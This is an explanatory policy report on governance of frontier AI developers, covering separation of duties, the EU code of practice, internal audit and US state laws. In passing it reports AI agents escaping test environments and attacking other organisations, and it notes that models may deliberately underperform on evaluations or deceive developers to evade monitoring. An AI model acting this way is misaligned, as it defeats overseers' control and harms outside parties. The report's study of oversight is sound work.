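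xAI promised three remedies. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The first would restore the separation of duties. The other two are compensating controls, since they help people notice a bad change after it has happened. Publication has the further advantage that outsiders can look for themselves, provided that the published text matches the one in use.

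The study's governance criteria cover committees, officers, auditors and channels for complaints, but not whether one employee can alter a live product alone. A company could therefore score well on all of them and still have this weakness.

### Two-person approval for model weights

A company can restore a system prompt as soon as someone notices the problem, although it can't recall the answers that users have already read. But it can't recover stolen weights, so the second person has to approve beforehand.

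The controls Anthropic described in October 2024 follow this logic. As in its 2023 scheme, an employee needs a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights, and must also use a physical security device. Compulsory review of production code, the step that apparently failed at xAI, is meant to stop anyone from building a way around the rule. Anthropic also planned to monitor access to the weights and to plant fake copies that would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them. It called these plans non-binding, though it later listed two-party authorisation among the controls it had in place.

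The arrangement still has a limit. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the misuse it feared at that level required many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through users defeating the safeguards than through theft. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but two-person approval exists largely to stop insiders, and it will stop a careless or opportunistic employee more reliably than a skilled one who knows the system, or two who act together.

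An executive who can order both people to approve is even harder to stop. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would prevent even a company's chief executive from bypassing its internal rules on use. It presents this as an industry-wide standard and does not commit to meeting it alone.

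## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Since August 2025, developers that offer the most advanced AI models in the European Union have had legal duties in addition to their own safety frameworks. The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, states these duties in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how a company can fulfil them. The code's chapter on safety and security mostly covers testing, reporting and protection against theft. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers internal governance and divides responsibility in much the same way as the rules for European banks.

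Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. For companies that do sign, the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

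### Which models the Act covers

The safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Since this would be hard to judge for a new model, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

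A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The calculation does not include the company's staff or revenue. In mid-2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that 5 to 15 companies worldwide were affected.

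A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Act lists criteria for designation, including the model's size, training data, test results, and reach. For example, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

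The Act therefore combines a threshold with designation, as the OCC's standards for American banks do. Unlike the OCC, the Commission has not said it will use designation only in extraordinary circumstances. It may well need this power when a small company trains a model on a larger model's output and so comes close to the larger model's abilities with far less compute.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act does not mention risk committees or auditors, so the governance requirements come from the code.

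### Who is responsible under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities. One is oversight, which means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. The code expects a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body to do this. Another responsibility is ownership, which means managing the risks. It belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product. These executives assign narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products.

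The code assigns support and monitoring to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Assurance means telling the board whether all of this works. For this, the code suggests a head of internal audit, with an internal audit team "or equivalent" and outside help where appropriate. The last three responsibilities correspond to the three lines model.

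A company that follows these arrangements, to the extent appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have met this part of the code. It may organise itself differently if it still defines the responsibilities clearly. The code also gives smaller companies a simpler way to qualify for the presumption.

| Responsibility | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | One board member with a supervisory role may do most of it |
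| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | The same |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products | At least one executive, with no stated bar on running research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with a team or equivalent | The board periodically assesses the process, for example by approving the yearly review of the framework |

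For the six-person developer described earlier, an outside director could oversee the process and approve the yearly review. The founder would be responsible for managing the risks, and a second executive would monitor them. Read literally, the simpler version would also let the founder do the monitoring, which European banking rules would not allow even at the smallest bank. The code is looser than those rules for large companies too, because it says internal auditors should have responsibilities only "if available".

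The code also requires the board to monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing requirement has no close equivalent in banking. Even excellent testers cannot test a model properly if the company has reserved all its chips for training the next one.

Finally, a company must promote a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and pay does not reward recklessness. Other examples are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, and that the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities in good faith.

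Most of these signs are easy to claim and hard for an outsider to check. The surveys are better evidence, as long as the company does not write the questions to get the answers it wants. Staff can also report violations without going through the company. PPC Land reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with providers.

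### Scaling by risk and by size

Under the code, the depth of an assessment and the detail of the documents that describe it should be proportionate to the model's risk. A company must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it can use lighter tests at other points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. It must update its report on its most capable models every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement model is less than a month away.

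The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The deadlines for reporting incidents also vary with the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. This order suggests that the drafters considered how quickly harm can spread as well as how bad it is.

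Besides the simpler roles in Commitment 8, the code allows small companies to give less detail in their model reports, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They still have to do the assessments, but the AI Office may learn less about the findings. Similarly, exempting small American public companies from the auditor's opinion saved them fees but left some weaknesses undisclosed.

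The EU's usual tests of size suit AI developers poorly. A small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. In May 2025 the Commission recommended adding a category for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The code gives both groups the simpler route. A developer needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so one with 200 researchers, €5 billion from investors and no sales could count as small.

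The AI Office has grounds to refuse such a company the lighter treatment. Under the code, simpler compliance should be possible "as proportionate", and the presumption under Commitment 8 depends on what suits the model's risks. But the AI Office would have to argue this case by case. A clearer rule would have reduced paperwork and committees for small companies but kept the ban on combining research with risk monitoring, which adds little burden and matters most where a founder dominates.

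### How much testing the law can justify

Proportionality also has a stricter meaning in EU law, where it limits what public authorities may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this legal test to the evaluation of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them, including Mougan, work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

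An EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim, necessary if no less burdensome measure would work as well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The regulator has some discretion when the judgement is technically complex, and courts will usually respect it.

An evaluation's effectiveness is how much its result reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the evaluation reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in ability, relates to the specific risk, and uses sound measurement methods. An evaluation that every new model passes is therefore of little use, even if it is inexpensive. An evaluation's burden includes the cost of developing and running it and how far it intrudes on the company's business, for instance by requiring access to sensitive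 parts of the model.

Suppose a basic test costs €10,000 and gives a rough idea of whether a model can find flaws in software. A second test costs €60,000 and reveals no more, so the AI Office could not justify requiring it. A third, more realistic test costs €100,000 and reveals much more. The basic and realistic tests can both be necessary in the legal sense, because neither has a cheaper equivalent. The AI Office must then decide whether the extra information is worth €90,000. It probably is for a model that may be close to dangerous, but it is not for one that can barely write a working program.

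The paper takes the example of criminals using a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compares three existing evaluation methods. HonestCyberEval points the model to the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but a company has to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers more flaws under more realistic conditions and seems to cost the most. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the results were concerning.

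Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how informative an evaluation is, or to weigh that against its burden. Their stepwise approach also assumes that a model which fails an easy task lacks the ability to do it. That may be wrong if the model detects the test and deliberately does badly, behaviour that Samwald and colleagues include in the code's definition of deception. A regulator would therefore need some evidence that the model had not deliberately done badly before concluding from an early failure that it lacks the ability.

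The burden also depends on the company's capacity, so a small company could argue for less testing than a large one with an equally dangerous model. The paper limits this argument to the extent that the company caused its own constraints. A developer that spent everything on training and hired no testers would have a weak case. Comparing the cost of testing with the cost of training, rather than with the number of staff, would be fairer because a company that can spend €50 million on training a model can usually afford €500,000 to test it.

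### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not on the list, nor were DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers. Of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, seven had signed at least part of the code.

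A signatory must write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template with a section on responsibilities, resources and culture. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary for the EU and its framework under California law.

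The document assigns responsibility first to companies. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's models in the EU and must comply with the code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks. Several people can propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to OpenAI Ireland's board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

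OpenAI's summary names a body for oversight but leaves unclear how the company meets much of the rest of Commitment 8. OpenAI does not identify a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or the executives responsible for each risk. It mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews and refers readers to an appendix of its *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it decides on releases. The full version that the AI Office receives may name more people, but the public cannot tell from the summary who would be accountable if, for example, the company underestimated a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

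As the provider in the EU, OpenAI's Irish company could perhaps refuse to put a model on the European market. OpenAI does not explain whether the Irish company's directors could stop training or internal use in the United States, where much of the risk would arise.

The framework differs from the *Preparedness Framework* mainly in purpose. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal minimums and keeps the older one for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework also has a much lower threshold for severe harm, set at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. The threshold in the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

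The older document tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The new one adds nuclear and radiological weapons and harmful manipulation, and treats self-improvement as part of a wider category, loss of control. It also replaces the "High" and "Critical" levels with three tiers, although the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the old definition of "Critical" almost word for word. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for manipulation, where it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

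OpenAI's framework says the company "may solicit" input from outside experts but does not commit it to doing so, whereas the code generally calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models unless the developer can justify an exception. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to draw up a plan if it finds that it has not complied. But it names no auditor, so the people who wrote the rules may also be the ones who check whether the company followed them.

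### An internal audit team for an AI developer

Commitment 8 lets companies decide how to design their internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Francesca Gomez and her co-authors set out the choices. As in Schuett's version, a chief audit executive leads the team and reports to the board. Each year the executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's biggest risks, and the board approves it.

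The auditors can examine three things:

| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations reveal what the model can do, and whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly, as users find new ways around safeguards | High |
| Systems | Access to weights, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
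| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can object and what the board learns | Slowest | Low |

Auditing governance alone is the cheapest choice, but it can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it failed to fix a known flaw that attackers then exploited. Such an audit might have approved the policies. Gomez and her co-authors therefore recommend a combination of approaches, although they note that it costs the most.

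A company can hire its own auditors, outsource the whole service, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may distrust their conclusions. Auditors who come from the safety team need a waiting period before they audit controls they helped to build. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it lacks context, as Schuett warned, and may want to sell the company consultancy.

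The authors prefer the mixed arrangement for its flexibility. A young company may still do better to start by outsourcing its internal audit. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixed arrangement as it grew, and mostly used its own auditors by 2024.

Access to secrets is harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a bank. Auditors of governance need organisation charts and board minutes, which carry little risk. Interviews and incident records show whether people follow the rules, but can expose weaknesses. Logs, test results and model weights are the most sensitive, but an auditor needs technical evidence of this kind to judge whether a model's safeguards work. The paper suggests giving auditors only the access their job requires, and having them study the most sensitive material in a computer environment from which they cannot export data.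 OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited and temporary access to the private reasoning of two models. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence should say so and offer only limited assurance.

Annual audits are the norm in other industries, but developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so an audit's findings may be three models out of date by the next annual audit. The paper keeps annual audits for governance and stable systems, and suggests more frequent audits where risk changes fastest. A quick review after an incident could take six to eight weeks. Automated checks could eventually run continuously, though they would need money, skilled staff and supervision. For a company new to internal audit, the paper recommends an annual plan with regular updates.

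Even a modest plan is a burden for a small developer. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to auditing cyber evaluations, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response, which is more than a year's work for one person. The six-person company could not afford it and would have to choose. It should probably start with access to the model's weights, because a leak is irreversible and an outside auditor can test access controls without studying the weights. The design is still a proposal, and the paper contains no evidence from an AI developer that it reduces risk.

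### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, access a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine for a start-up could exceed its annual revenue.

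The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law and what data they used for training. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Published accounts do not mention questions about who inside a company is responsible for risk.

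The next requests followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission first approached the companies about these incidents in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

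That admission exposes a weakness in the code's reporting system, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the November questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has some help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

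In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts some research activities and the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

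The code supports that view, since its signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission might be unable to fine a developer whose unreleased model attacks another company's computers, even though it could fine the developer for a poor report on a model it sells.

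## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that cover how frontier developers use models internally as well as the models they sell. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 later in 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the three laws share most of their definitions and duties, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

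Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect includes every major frontier developer in the world.

### Who is covered

Under all three laws, a company is a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning.

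The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. A small laboratory controlled by a technology giant therefore counts as large, while an independent laboratory with no sales does not, even if it has raised billions of dollars from minority investors. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $5 billion in a single year does not count as large until the following January.

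New York first chose a different test, under which a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to bring the bill into line with California's law. The final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

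### Duties for every developer and for large ones

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

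The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a criminal group could steal a developer's weights and the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

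A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

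| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Special protection for employees who report risks | Yes, with a right to sue | No | Yes, but the act creates no right to sue |
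| Large developers must disclose their main owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What developers must disclose about internal governance

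A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company institutes "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the other processes. None of the laws requires a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Commitment 8 of the EU code divides responsibility among named roles, whereas a large developer in California could probably comply by writing a few paragraphs about a committee of executives. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding because it requires a description "in detail".

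Two of the other subjects may reveal more. The developer must explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as outsiders, and this explanation should show whether it separates duties.

The laws also make the company's promises binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, and one that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. These rules would not allow the unexplained changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made to their frameworks in 2025. However, the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", so that the company has fewer commitments it could break.

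New York may eventually require more. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, administers the law. The office can make rules to implement the act and may require further reporting, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly. It can't order changes in governance as a bank supervisor can, but its staff will have colleagues in the department who know how to read a risk policy sceptically.

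### Employees who report risks

California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. Only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents are covered. An engineer on another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has amended its general law to protect any employee who reports a breach of SB 315 in good faith.

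California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting problems, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. The requirements are the same in both states, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law.

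California gives employees the stronger remedy. Covered employees can sue and recover lawyers' fees. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections matter at a frontier developer because few outsiders know enough to notice that an evaluation was rushed or a result left out.

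### Penalties

Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and the main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions. Compliance by smaller developers therefore depends mostly on goodwill, although an employee in California could still sue over retaliation.

The fines are also small relative to the revenue of the companies subject to them. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. It is about 0.002% for Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. The EU could fine a company with that revenue up to 3%, or about $1.4 billion. Publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the state fines.

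### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. That section obliges the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must examine what staff did as well as what the company wrote. For example, if the framework requires two people to approve any copying of model weights, the auditor could look for both approvals in the access log.

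The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a developer with a lax framework could get a clean report on a dangerous model. But the report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. This requirement is the most useful governance provision in the three laws, because Ellul and Yerramilli's research on banks suggests that a risk officer's authority matters more than whether the post exists.

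The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring such experts. The law defines independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

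These conditions leave some gaps. The developer chooses and pays its auditor without needing anyone's approval. The law does not specify whether selling consulting services to the developer counts as a financial interest, and it does not stop an auditor from taking a job at the company a month after the audit.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company can require that the review take place at its offices and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the company can still remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives an unredacted framework.

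The industry helped shape these terms. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the provisions on auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of company secrets in response to concerns from Anthropic, among others. Lawmakers also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes were sensible, since an auditor who leaks details of a model's defences could do real damage.

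### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, is voluntary for developers. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The criteria must cover whether an auditor employs technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. As in Illinois, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also decide how to suspend an auditor, for instance for misrepresenting facts in a report.

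Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but they have a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

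AB 1405 regulates the auditors. By January 2029 the agency must open a public registry, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. This test is broader than the financial test in Illinois. But lawmakers dropped a rule that would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a later offer still has a reason to be lenient.

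Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors but does not register or license those auditors. California will regulate auditors, though its rules will not require frontier developers to hire them. An auditor in Illinois could cite a California designation as proof of competence, but California's registry may open a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

### Attempts to override state laws

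Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption, but it has not yet done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

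This pressure has had some effect in other states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue tests as California's died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not override state law.

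The main threat to the three laws is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three laws. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to set only minimum requirements, so that more protective state laws would survive. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement if the federal law required less, but someone would have to decide which of two differently worded laws is more protective.

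At a 1 December debate reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That objection is fair for some state AI laws but weak for these three, because they use nearly identical definitions and reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind the failed bill, opposed freezing state rules even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." A House draft had proposed a freeze of that length in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

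Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill that cancels state laws without replacing them now looks unlikely to pass. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a strong federal minimum standard is not assured either.

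### Regulating the company or the model

Coverage under the three laws depends on both the model and the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company rather than the individual model. This makes sense for internal governance because a board committee or an internal auditor belongs to a company, and the same access controls and release procedures usually protect all its models. An unfinished model can also be dangerous before any release rule covers it.

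A company-based rule still needs a threshold for which companies it covers. A revenue threshold excludes a laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover such a laboratory earlier, but it would exclude a company that gets good results with little spending, and the state would need access to private accounts to verify the amounts.

The best arguments for a compute threshold are practical. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's thresholds every year and to consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well because a developer must plan its computing before it trains a model. Outsiders can partly verify how much compute was used from a cloud provider's bills, though less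 easily if the developer owns its chips.

A capability test does worse on all three. Its result is unknown until the model exists, experts may disagree about it, and the model may deliberately do badly. But it comes closest to measuring danger, and the link between compute and danger keeps changing. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though many of those 200 will probably be far behind the frontier.

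Suppose a company with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue trains a model that is as good as any at finding flaws in software. Because the model learns partly from a larger model's answers, training takes only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company would have no duties under the three state laws, although the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk. If training had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to publish a short report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a framework or audit and would not face any of the main fines.

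If a retailer with $50 billion in revenue used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a customer service model that can barely write a program, the state laws would not apply to it. If it used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on an equally poor model, it would have to meet every requirement, including the Illinois audit.

| Trigger | Little revenue, highly capable model | High revenue, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Misses it | Covers it unnecessarily |
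| Company spending on AI research | Covers it only if the company spends heavily | Covers it if the company spends heavily |
| Training compute | Covers it only if training was compute-intensive | Covers it only if training was compute-intensive |
| Model capability | Covers it, once someone has tested the model properly | Exempts it |
| Compute and revenue together, as in the state laws | Light duties at most | Full duties above 10²⁶ operations, otherwise none |

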